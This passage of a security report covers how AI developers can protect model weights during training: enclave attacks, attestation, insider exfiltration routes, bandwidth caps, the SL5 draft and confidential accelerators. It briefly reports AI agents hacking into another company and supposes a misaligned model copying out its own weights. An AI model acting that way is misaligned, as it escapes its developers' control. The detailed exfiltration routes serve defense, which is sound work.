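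AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. NVIDIA likewise excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats CC mode is meant to stop. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD TEEs* mentions advisories only from Intel and AMD.

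Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address, while *AMD SEV-SNP* treats the attacks as confirming that physical threats belong outside the threat model. The chip makers disclosed this exclusion in their technical papers, and it matters little to a customer who worries about hackers in the hypervisor. For a developer that wants to keep its weights from the operator, Schneier's objection is stronger, because the operator is the one party that can always reach the hardware.

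### Guards and locked racks

Each of the available defenses works differently depending on whether the thief is one of the operator's employees or the operator itself.

| Defense | One employee | The operator itself |
|---|---|---|
| Guards, cameras and locked racks | Strong if someone watches the repair work | None, unless the developer controls them |
| A list of approved processors | Strong together with guards | Weak |
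| Revoking stolen keys | Useful once someone discovers the theft | Weak |
| Memory encryption with freshness | Strong against all three attacks | Strong, but Intel and AMD servers lack it |

Large cloud companies guard their buildings well. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it in a working server and get the data out, and several people would probably notice.

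Guards will let in a technician with a badge, and replacing memory is routine work, so it matters more whether a second person or a camera watches the open server. Fitting an attack device normally means switching the server off, which would interrupt a training job. Real hardware faults also interrupt jobs, so an interruption alone would not reveal the attack. A developer could ask for a record of every repair and withhold keys from a repaired server until someone has inspected it.

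A data center's guards can't be relied on to stop the operator from stealing the weights, because they work for the operator. A developer that rents a whole data hall could negotiate for its own cameras, seals and staff. Without them, the main obstacle to theft is the number of employees who would have to keep it secret.

A government could order the operator to cooperate. The 2026 review raises concerns about national security letters, which are US demands for records that forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A demand for records probably could not force a company to tap a memory bus, but other legal powers or other countries' laws may be able to.

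The review also quotes Dionna Glaze, who pushed for more transparent firmware at Google before leaving in 2025. She considers removing the host from the trust boundary a bad goal, and thinks the real purpose of confidential computing is to make forced disclosure too expensive. A $1,000 device weakens that argument because it makes the equipment cheap. The risk of a whistleblower remains, and it may deter a company with many customers more than the price of equipment does.

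Guards can't stop software from stealing the same kind of secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack, published in May, that extracts the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors without any physical device. The attackers run their own code on the chip's security processor, then read the secret from its fuses. Milan is an older generation, so a developer can refuse it, but the attack shows that keeping attestation keys out of main memory, as AMD does, is not a complete defense.

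### Tying attestation to a machine and a place

Attestation normally shows what is running but not where. However, every server processor with an enclave has a unique identifier, so the broker can reject any that is not on a list. Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the processor it came from, so a key from an unlisted server, such as one in someone's garage, would fail. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) presents a tool in which the organization that manages the machines signs their identifiers. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds, or about 20 seconds of computing in total for 2,000 servers with two processors each.

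Intel is developing its own version, a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, which Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) specify in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. The statements last five years by default, which is too long for a machine that might be sold or stolen, and Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers. AMD offers cloud companies an attestation key that shows which company runs a machine, but Sakurai doubts that other organizations can get one.

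According to the 2026 review, Microsoft's Azure includes an operator signature in its attestation. Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines had none, though Google was reportedly working on one. A developer with a large contract can ask for the identifiers of its servers and put them in the broker's policy without waiting for a standard.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) tie the virtual machine to a particular server using a second security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, which the data center's owner certifies. They assume that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue from a physical attack than it could gain. Sakurai likewise excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. Both schemes can therefore show a customer who trusts the data center that its workload is running there, but neither protects a developer from the data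 center itself.

A list of approved processors still makes theft harder for one employee, who has to attach the device to an approved server inside the guarded building instead of using a private one. If that succeeds even once, the stolen key belongs to an approved processor, and reports forged with it can come from anywhere. The broker could catch some of them by accepting requests only from the cluster's network and checking each against the scheduler's record of restarts. An operator that controls both the network and the scheduler could evade those checks.

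Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organizations that rely on enclaves, physically verify machines and record their identifiers in a shared registry to avoid relying on the operator's claims. The review found that only this human inspection was working in 2026, and that continuous monitoring had not yet been implemented. An inspection also covers only the day of the visit, and a large cluster has thousands of processors to inspect.

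### Revoking a stolen key

The developer can remove a compromised processor from its own list at once, while Sakurai notes that revocation by the chip maker may take longer. Detecting the compromise is harder, because a device that only eavesdrops leaves no trace in the attestation reports and a dishonest operator will not disclose the attack.

An employee's theft might be discovered when a colleague finds the device or an alarm records the visit. Revocation then stops further forged reports, but the thief keeps any checkpoint key that the broker has already released. The developer can encrypt later checkpoints under a new key, but this protects only future training.

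Resetting the machines before a run is more useful. The 2026 review explains that a factory reset gives an Intel machine a new identity, so statements of ownership for the old one no longer match. If the developer's list contains only the new identities, a key extracted during shipping or an earlier rental no longer works. An operator could still extract the new key after the reset.

### Memory encryption with freshness

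The lasting fix is to change the encryption with every write and track which version is the latest. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did this by including a counter for each block of memory in the encryption. The same content therefore looked different each time it was written, and old content replayed by an attacker failed the integrity check.

The method has high overhead on a server with a large memory. The processor has to protect the counters too, usually with a tree in which each counter protects a group of counters below it and the top one stays on the chip. With eight counters to a group, 512 MB of memory needs about 8 levels and 2 TB needs about 12. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, the counters would take up 250 GB of the 2 TB. Intel dropped the stronger encryption when it moved SGX to servers. Chuang and colleagues put the new limit on protected memory at 1 TB,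 up from 512 MB.

Software can imitate the effect by adding a changing value to each block it writes. Intel warns that adding a random value only once just makes the dictionary larger, and that changing it on every write takes extra storage. The extra storage would be wasteful for terabytes of optimizer state, but could be practical for the few keys that unlock everything else. The developer would need encryption libraries that add these changing values, and could not rewrite Intel's signing enclave to do the same.

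Intel has said it cannot change the memory encryption through a microcode update, so servers already in use will keep the weakness. In September 2026 Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix, and neither Intel nor AMD appears to have announced one since. The 2025 attacks did not cover NVIDIA's Vera processor. A developer considering a Vera Rubin rack should ask whether its main memory is protected against repeated ciphertext and replay, because NVIDIA's promise of a rack-wide enclave does not establish this.

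## The developer's own staff and the code inside the enclave

Attestation can show that a machine is running the program the developer approved, but not that the program keeps the weights inside the enclave. One of the developer's own engineers can get the weights out without attacking any hardware if they can change the training code, the system that builds it, or the key broker's policy.

Suppose such an engineer adds a line to the training program that saves a second, unencrypted copy of every checkpoint to a storage account the engineer controls. The engineer is allowed to publish new versions alone, and adds the new program's hash to the broker's policy. At the next launch, the GPUs are genuine, CC mode is on and every measurement matches, so the broker releases the key and the program begins copying checkpoints to the engineer's account. Repeating the attestation would not reveal this,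 because the machine is running a program the policy allows.

The same thing could happen by accident. If the program reads the storage address from a settings file that it fetches after attestation, one wrong line in that file redirects the checkpoints without changing any hash. In its design for deploying finished models in confidential containers, NVIDIA acknowledges that the enclave ensures that verified software runs but does not prevent flaws in that software.

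### Code, builds and key policies

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes how such weaknesses get into an enclave. It covers only inference, but a training enclave depends on its code, build system and key policy in the same way.

Enclave code for inference is easier to review than enclave code for training. An inference program only has to load and run a model, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect a well-designed one to serve many models with few changes. Reviewers can therefore study it closely. Training code changes far more often, and every new version needs another review.

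The build system turns source code into the program that machines run. Someone who controls it can add malicious code that a reviewer would miss even after reading every line of the source. The white paper cites a 2016 conference talk on Intel's SGX, which showed that enclave build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them. Third-party software inside the enclave, including the operating system's kernel and libraries such as PyTorch, is another risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs, which is probably harder for a large training system than for an inference server.

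Changing the key policy may be simpler than changing any code. In the white paper's example, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and edits the policy of the cloud's key service to grant themselves access. A dishonest administrator at the developer could do the same without breaking in. If the developer runs the key service on its own machines, the cloud account no longer controls access to the key, but the people who run those machines can still reach it.

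A stricter design generates the key inside an enclave and never lets it out. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. The enclave that holds the key may then have to run continuously, which complicates the engineering. Each new version of the training program also needs the key, so someone still has to decide which versions may receive it.

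If the developer withdraws a flawed program but leaves it in the policy, an attacker can also start that program, exploit the flaw and obtain the key. A developer that released new training code every day of a 100-day run would have to remove 99 old versions from the policy.

The white paper also suggests keeping the key service offline until someone needs to load a model. That could suit a finished model that rarely restarts. A training job that restarts eight times a day needs the key service online at all hours, although the developer could still lock the policy against edits between releases.

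### Building the program twice

A reproducible build produces a bit-for-bit identical file whenever someone builds the same source code with the same tools. Two teams can therefore build the program on separate machines and compare the hashes. If one build system has added something, the hashes differ, and the developer can hold back the release until it knows why.

Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packing it into a container and producing the final enclave image. Where that isn't possible, reviewers can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but this is probably slower and less certain.

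Comparing hashes cannot reveal tampering that affects both builds. If the two teams use the same altered compiler, or the malicious line is in the source code, the hashes will still match. Some training software also compiles GPU kernels while the job is running, so the measured image contains the compiler but not the kernels it will produce. A developer that wanted a signature on all the code its GPUs run would have to compile those kernels in advance.

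### Two approvals and no logins

The engineer in the example succeeded because one person could both write and release the code. The broker could require signatures from two employees on different teams before it accepts a new program or any other change to its policy. Disabling this requirement must also take both signatures, because otherwise a single administrator could turn it off and then approve changes alone.

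A second reviewer would probably catch the extra checkpoint copy, because an unfamiliar storage address is easy to spot, but a subtle bug that looks like an ordinary mistake is much harder to catch. Two-person control also fails if one employee can supply both approvals, for example with a security key borrowed from a colleague.

Reviewing releases achieves little if engineers can log in to the virtual machine during training. Someone with command-line access can copy the weights without changing the program's approved hash. A notebook that runs whatever code a researcher enters creates the same risk. A strict enclave therefore accepts no interactive logins, and engineers can act on the model only through programs that others have approved.

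### How long 2 TB takes to leave

Reviewers will sometimes miss a malicious change, so a developer may also want to limit how fast data can leave. The time a thief needs is easy to calculate:

days = size in bits ÷ (limit in bits per second × 86,400)

A trillion-parameter model has 2 TB of weights. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, sending them takes 185 days.

| Outgoing limit | Weights at 16 bits (2 TB) | Weights rounded to 4 bits (0.5 TB) |
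|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

The right-hand column is safer to plan around, because a thief may accept some loss of quality. At 1 megabit per second, a thief could send out a rounded copy in less than half of a 100-day run. A copy made that early would be worth much less than the finished model, but the limit must remain after training ends, for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

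A tight limit on outgoing data suits pre-training better than inference, because pre-training needs to send out almost nothing. Engineers mainly need measurements of how training is going, though even these can be too large in raw form. If each of 16,000 GPUs reported 100 four-byte numbers per step, each step's report would be 6.4 MB and take 51 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. Averaging each number across the GPUs first would reduce the report to 400 bytes.

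The bandwidth limit has to surround the stored checkpoints as well as the GPUs. A job that saves 14 TB every ten minutes sends an average of 187 gigabits per second to storage, so no useful limit can be placed between the GPUs and the storage. If the encrypted checkpoints are kept outside the limit, a dishonest employee can steal the weights by sending out only the 256-bit key, which takes a quarter of a millisecond at 1 megabit per second. A developer that rents machines would therefore need dedicated storage inside the limit. It would also have to carry backups to another site on encrypted disks, because sending a full checkpoint at that rate would take three and a half years.

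On rented machines, the operator would normally enforce the limit because it runs the network. This could work well against a dishonest employee of the developer, who has no control over the operator's equipment. The enclave, in turn, keeps the operator's staff away from the weights. Two employees working together, one at each company, could get past both protections.

Smaller secrets pass through easily. BakerHostetler says Linwei Ding took more than 1,000 files from Google. If the files averaged 1 MB each, transferring 1,000 of them at 1 megabit per second would take just over two hours.

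### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

Draft 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, written in March 2026 for defense against the most capable states, combines most of these measures in its Weight Enclaves, the isolated parts of a network that hold the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues put every task that needs direct access to the weights inside a Weight Enclave, including training, inference and research into how the model works internally. Only software on an approved list can run there, once the developer has tested and signed it, and interactive coding environments are banned. Sensitive operations on weights require two authorized people, at least one of them a custodian with the highest of five levels of vetting, and staff may not work alone in the secure areas that hold the machines. Thiergart and colleagues emphasize the two-person approvals in their draft because they doubt that a private company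 can screen out every employee working for a foreign state.

Hardware at the boundary caps outgoing data, so the cap holds even if nobody detects the theft. The draft gives no figure and leaves each developer to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than any data that needs to leave, and calls for other controls where they aren't.

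Approving every program separately may not be enough to protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone combines individually permitted operations to extract data. One operation might select a few weights, another might turn numbers into text, and a third might write text to the training log. Each has a legitimate use, but someone who controls their order could copy the model into the log piece by piece.

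The draft describes two possible defenses. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or the developer could merge many small operations into larger kernels and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. Thiergart and colleagues list the feasibility of both defenses for training as an open question, and they write that current AI chips have no mechanism against composition attacks. For now, a list of signed operations therefore gives less protection than it appears to.

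The draft also leaves open how a developer could train one model across several sites. Each Weight Enclave must stay within a single facility, and no network may directly connect two of them. Anything above the bandwidth limit must travel on encrypted disks or other physical media. If two sites trained a trillion-parameter model together using data parallelism, each would have to send about 2 TB of gradients at every step. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer for a single step would take 18.5 days, and Kimi K2's training took roughly 230,000 steps.

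As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving gradients between sites on physical media once a day during reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. A 100-day pre-training run on that schedule would get 100 exchanges, so each site would have to train largely on its own. The researchers accept that multi-site training may be infeasible under their rules, and they ask for evidence on whether long-distance links could withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row.

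The draft counts a misaligned AI model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a possible insider that might try to copy its own weights out. This version has no measures specific to that threat, though many of its existing measures would also apply.

### What developers say about their own staff

When RAND recommended confidential computing in 2024, it also recommended keeping weights on fewer systems, authorizing fewer people to access them, and setting up insider-threat programs. It said none of these was yet in wide use. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against organized criminals and insiders, which developers are meant to introduce over 6 to 12 months.

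Anthropic has published the most specific account of internal access among the companies covered here. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. The company had also begun to limit outgoing bandwidth around systems that hold weights. It called these limits preliminary, but said that introducing them had forced it to understand how data leaves its systems.

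Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its standard covers, and defined them as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. That definition probably includes much of a training team. Anthropic promised further work on sophisticated insiders in a shorter statement on the same measures, but still acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security could not counter them.

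SiliconANGLE (2025) described an OpenAI system called "tenting", which restricts information about a project to the people working on it, and internal systems that block internet connections by default. ITPro quotes the company as saying it relies on controls over outgoing data and insider-risk programs, among other measures.

In The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in a single repository and that anyone with access could see the details of many projects. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain the weights, and that the company keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

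Reading training code is less dangerous than changing it, but a reader, who may be an outsider, can search it for flaws to exploit. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and reached the shared repository, according to The Indian Express. A hacker who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's permissions, so requiring a second approval helps against hackers as well as dishonest staff.

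By November, OpenAI had gone further by putting network barriers around its training clusters that cut a whole cluster off. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these barriers and argues for training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI built the barriers mainly to contain its models after some of its agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. They should also make it harder for an employee to send weights out, though one with physical access could still carry out a disk.

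### The cost to research

Researchers change training code daily and need to look at weights to find out why a run is going wrong. If every change needs a test, a signature and a second approval, they will try fewer ideas. According to The Indian Express, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense.

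OpenAI's experience partly supports the objection. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter security in the company's research environments caused great cost and delays. A significant number of jobs were still on hold in August while engineers moved them to the new setup. But most of that work involved changing systems already in use to isolate models that can run code and use the internet. The delays are therefore weak evidence about the cost of signing training code in a system designed for it.

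Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on code changes, and extra reviews for some of them, in repositories that hold weights or security infrastructure. It says these rules protect against tampering without significantly reducing engineering speed, partly because its model, Claude, helps review routine changes. The rules are much looser than those of a Weight Enclave, where nobody can run an unsigned program.

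Pre-training should be easier to control than most research because developers can test ideas on small models first, then use whichever methods worked in the full run. Thiergart and colleagues therefore let researchers run experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves, where code doesn't have to pass the full human review.

Waiting for approval costs the most when a fault has stopped the full run. A $500 million run that lasts 100 days costs about $208,000 an hour. If 20 urgent fixes each kept the cluster idle for two extra hours, the delays would cost about $8.3 million, or 1.7 percent of the total. That is well below the 10 to 13 percent that enclaves might add. A developer could reduce this cost by keeping two reviewers on call day and night, as it probably already does with the engineers who keep the run going.

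Inspecting the weights is harder to reconcile with strict control. A signed diagnostic program could report the average and largest values in each layer, which may be enough to trace a sudden jump in the loss. But staff would need a new program and another approval to answer a question that nobody anticipated, so an answer that once took minutes could take hours. The delay would hurt interpretability researchers most, because they study what the parts of a model compute and often choose the next test after seeing the last result. They could explore on smaller or older models outside the enclave, but some behavior may appear only in the newest model.

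Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the possibility of hiding the weights of models with dangerous capabilities even from the developer, starting on the first day of pre-training. They leave the design of such a system to others.

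## Other chips, and designs that do not trust the host processor

NVIDIA's CC mode needs a confidential virtual machine, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can expose weights on the GPU even if the GPU itself has no flaw.

The alternative is an accelerator (a GPU or another chip for AI arithmetic) that protects the weights without relying on the host processor. The developer encrypts the model and the training text on its own premises and gives the key only to the accelerator. The accelerator blocks the host's access to accelerator memory before decrypting anything, and encrypts whatever it sends back. The host processor only stores and moves ciphertext, so an attacker who reads the host's memory or forges its attestation still can't read the weights.

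### Graviton

Designs that do not trust the host processor grew out of one that still trusted it in part. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposed a GPU enclave that would isolate a program from the GPU's driver, the operating system and the hypervisor. NVIDIA's GPUs lacked the necessary security features, so the researchers emulated those features on ordinary cards. The overhead was 17 to 33 percent, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic to and from the GPU.

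Graviton removed the driver from the trusted computing base but still trusted the host processor. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the designs that rely on an Intel SGX enclave in the host. Graviton does not appear to have become a product.

### Graphcore's confidential accelerator

Vaswani and Volos later helped put a stronger version into a real chip, the GC200 from the accelerator company Graphcore. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes security circuits that take up less than 1 percent of the chip.

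The GC200 suits this approach because its compiler schedules almost everything in advance. The chip has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory, and the compiler sets what each core will compute and when it will fetch data. This leaves little for the host to determine once the job starts. A GPU's driver, by contrast, issues commands throughout a job, so the GPU's owner has to trust the host's software to some extent.

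A training job runs as follows:

1. The developer compiles the training program on a trusted computer. It encrypts the program, the starting weights and the training data, and uploads them to the operator.
2. A security controller on the accelerator's board switches the chip into a trusted mode, which blocks the host from its memory and settings. The controller also wipes the memory.
3. The controller signs an attestation report covering the firmware, the chip's settings and the job.
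4. The developer checks the report and sends the decryption keys, encrypted so that only the controller can read them.
5. The chip fetches the program and data in blocks of up to 1 KB. Circuits near the PCIe connection decrypt each block and check its authentication tag.
6. The same circuits encrypt checkpoints and the finished model on their way out.

The compiler also assigns every block a unique number, and the cores reject any block with the wrong number. This stops the host from repeating or reordering data. The numbers don't depend on the model, so a developer can encrypt its training data once and use it for several runs. Checkpoints leave the chip already encrypted for storage, whereas with NVIDIA's CC mode the training software has to encrypt them again. As with NVIDIA's design, the host could still return an old checkpoint in place of the latest one.

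Vaswani and colleagues measured actual training, which is rare in this field, but only on very small models. They trained image classifiers on a standard set of 60,000 tiny images. The largest model, ResNet-110, has fewer than two million weights and took 1,123 seconds to train with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3 percent. For the smallest, ResNet-20, the overhead was 58 percent. Nearly all the extra time went into setting up the encryption circuits, which the prototype's firmware did slowly. The researchers expect start-up time to be negligible in a run that lasts days or weeks, which seems right for a single chip.

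A foundation model needs many chips, and the prototype supported only one. The GC200 has about 900 MB of on-chip memory, enough for the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a 56-million-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter. Holding a trillion-parameter model entirely in on-chip memory would take almost 18,000 chips, and the GC200 doesn't encrypt the links between chips. Keeping part of the model in outside memory would reduce the number of chips, but they would then have to encrypt and decrypt that part constantly.

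The security controller was also a separate chip, so someone with physical access could attack its connection to the accelerator. Vaswani and colleagues say a later generation could fix both problems by moving the controller onto the main chip and encrypting the links. They had not yet implemented a secure way to resume from a checkpoint, which long training runs need, and they left attempts to break the enclave for later work. The protection was built into physical circuits, but these ran on a development board that was not meant for production, and Graphcore does not appear to have sold the protection to customers.

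### Ascend-CC and the order of tasks

Dhar and colleagues, at Huawei's research center in Zurich and ETH Zurich, wanted the same independence from the host without designing new hardware or giving up PyTorch, so they changed the firmware and software of Huawei's existing Ascend 910A accelerator.

PyTorch still runs on the untrusted host, so the host could read the accelerator's memory after the weights have been decrypted, or send the accelerator a task that copies the weights out.

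Ascend-CC handles the first danger by performing the steps in a fixed order. The host loads the encrypted model into the accelerator's memory and sends a command to start the job. The accelerator's own control processor then removes the host's access to that memory. Decryption begins only if this succeeds; otherwise the job stops. After the computation, the accelerator encrypts the output before allowing the host to read that part of memory again.

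For the second danger, the accelerator checks the list of tasks. Suppose a job has three tasks: copy in the data, multiply two matrices, and copy out the result. The developer computes an authentication code over the programs for these tasks, in that order. The host reports the memory address where it has placed each program, and the developer computes a second code over the addresses. Once the host is locked out, the accelerator checks both codes against what is actually in its queue and memory. If the host has replaced the multiplication with a program that copies weights into the output, the check fails and the weights stay encrypted. (The full protocol lets one company supply the model and another the data. In pre-training, the developer usually supplies both.)

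The SL5 draft suggests this check as one of two defenses against composition attacks. The check guarantees only that the accelerator runs the approved sequence, so weights will still leak if the developer approves a sequence that leaks them.

Dhar and colleagues tested only inference. The slowdown was generally below 0.1 percent for Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It reached 16 percent for a 125-million-parameter model with very short prompts, where there was less computation to hide the time spent on encryption. These figures are a poor guide to training, because an inference job decrypts the weights once and then exchanges only small amounts of text with the host.

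The encryption runs on four general-purpose cores in the accelerator, at 6.1 GB/s at best and about 1.6 GB/s on larger pieces of data. Saving a 13.7 GB share of a checkpoint would take 2 to 9 seconds, which is tolerable. Exchanging gradients would be a bigger problem. In the earlier 41-billion-parameter example, each GPU sent about 20 GB and received about 20 GB per step. Encrypting and decrypting this data on these cores would take at least 6.6 seconds, compared with an estimated 2 to 4 seconds on NVIDIA's slow path through the host. An accelerator for large-scale training would almost certainly need dedicated encryption circuits.

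Ascend-CC was a working prototype on real hardware, but the argument for its security is informal and excludes side channels, and no outside team appears to have tested it. Huawei does not appear to have released Ascend-CC as a product.

### What the SL5 draft asks of an accelerator

The SL5 draft requires much of what these prototypes were meant to provide. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator to have its own root of trust, with an identity key installed at the factory and key storage that the host cannot access. The accelerator must control its own memory isolation, so that even an administrator with full control of the host cannot override it. Accelerators must encrypt the links between them and authenticate each other without the host's help. They may run only signed code, and their computing cores and memory must be protected against tampering.

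| Requirement | NVIDIA Blackwell | Graphcore prototype | Ascend-CC prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own root of trust | Yes | Yes, on a separate chip | Yes |
| Isolation controlled by the accelerator | Depends on the processor's enclave | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Yes, within a server | No | Not tested |
| Checks on the code it runs | Depends on the processor's enclave | Yes | Yes, including task order |
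| Protection against tampering | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks | Exposed connections on the board | Not tested |

Blackwell depends on the processor in two rows because an attacker who controls the confidential virtual machine can make the GPU copy out the weights despite its firewall, and because only the processor's attestation can show which training program is running.

None of the three meets the whole list. Blackwell is the only one a developer can rent for a large run, and its main gap is the one the prototypes were built to close. Thiergart and colleagues call Ascend-CC promising, but warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers can influence them only while the chip is being designed. A developer planning a run for 2027 will have to choose among chips that are already finished.

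A design like this should suit pre-training better than most other AI work, because the developer can prepare the text in advance and the program repeats the same loop for months. Mixture-of-experts models may be harder to support because they route tokens to different experts at each step, and a compiler can't plan that traffic exactly. The developer would also depend entirely on the accelerator's maker, though a developer using CC mode already has to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD.

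### Google's TPUs

Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and rents them to other companies. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, divides the eighth generation into four systems. TPU 8t is for large-scale pre-training and connects up to 9,600 chips. TPU 8tx is for confidential inference, and Google also recommends it for small-scale training. In November 2026 the page listed both as "coming soon".

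According to AMD, which supplies the host processor, the 8tx is the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. It uses AMD's SEV to encrypt the host's memory, and verifies a TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. The 8tx should therefore avoid the staging buffer that slows NVIDIA's GPUs. But its security still depends on the host processor, and the TEE.fail attack worked against AMD processors of the same generation.

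Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t. It differs in the network and the host, where an AMD processor replaces Google's Arm-based Axion. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests that Google chose AMD because the confidential systems it has already audited run only on Intel and AMD processors. If so, the host may be a bigger obstacle to a confidential 8t than the TPU.

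"Small-scale" could still cover a large model. Each 8tx chip has 216 GB of memory, according to TechRadar, so 75 of them could hold the 16 TB that a trillion-parameter model needs during training. Google has not published key details of the system's security. A developer would need to know how many chips can share one protected group and whether the links between them are encrypted.

TechRadar also reports that some customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centers, and that a Google executive argued it lowers the risk from people with physical access, even in other companies' buildings. There is reason to be cautious about this claim, because AMD excludes physical attacks from what SEV-SNP protects against.

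Google already runs hardened TPUs for Private AI Compute, a service that processes users' data with Google's models. In a technical brief, Google describes machines that run only attested software, block administrators from the workloads and encrypt traffic among themselves. This shows that Google can build such a system across several machines. But the brief covers serving models rather than training them. Google also both operates the machines and develops the models, so the service does not help a company that wants to hide its weights from Google.

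Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* states that TPUs cannot be attached to confidential virtual machines. As of early December 2026, an outside developer that pre-trains on rented TPUs therefore has to trust Google with the weights.

### Trainium, Instinct and the least protected fleet

There appears to be no public outside test of confidential training on Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's Instinct accelerators, including those in AMD's Helios racks, so it is harder to establish what protection they offer. The 8tx provides no evidence about Instinct because AMD supplied only its host processor.

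A confidential virtual machine is not enough to protect the weights if the accelerator has no protected mode. A developer should ask Amazon or AMD whether the accelerator signs its own attestation report, what stops the host from reading its memory, and whether the links between chips and between servers are encrypted. Until the developer has written answers, it should assume that the operator can read the weights.

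The protections on other chips matter even to a developer that does all its pre-training on NVIDIA's GPUs, because large developers often use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, plans to use up to one million TPUs for its Claude models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google deploys new Axion CPUs and seventh-gen Ironwood TPU*. If a developer pre-trains a model in NVIDIA enclaves and then fine-tunes it on unprotected accelerators at another cloud company, that company can copy the finished weights without attacking an enclave.

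The key broker can prevent this by releasing the model's key only to machines that have a protected accelerator. The developer could then use its unprotected chips only for smaller experiments and less valuable models, which could leave it short of computing power for the model it most wants to protect.

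## Who sells confidential training, who buys it, and why

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have said publicly that it pre-trains a foundation model inside GPU enclaves. Developers have reason to want the protection, because they rent many of their machines from companies that build competing models. Operators and chip makers also have reasons to sell it.

### Renting from rivals

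The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centers, while younger developers like Anthropic and OpenAI have to rent computing capacity from others. Most of Anthropic's largest suppliers also compete with it.

| Supplier | Anthropic's spending commitment | Builds its own large models |
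|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Yes |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, through 2033 | Yes |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, through 2036 | Yes |
| Nscale | $45 billion | No |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Yes |

The Nscale figure comes from The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026). The other figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, as reported in two Hindustan Times articles, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* and *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

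In April 2026 Anthropic called Amazon its primary training provider and said it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. Anthropic also trains on Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs, so NVIDIA's enclaves could protect only part of its training.

In May Anthropic took over all the computing capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, mainly to serve subscribers. Its finished models therefore presumably run on a direct rival's hardware. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Elon Musk explaining that his company had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

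OpenAI also spreads its work across several suppliers. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, describes Microsoft's computing and NVIDIA's chips as the foundation of OpenAI's growth. Its current partners also include Amazon's cloud, Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft and Amazon build models that compete with OpenAI's.

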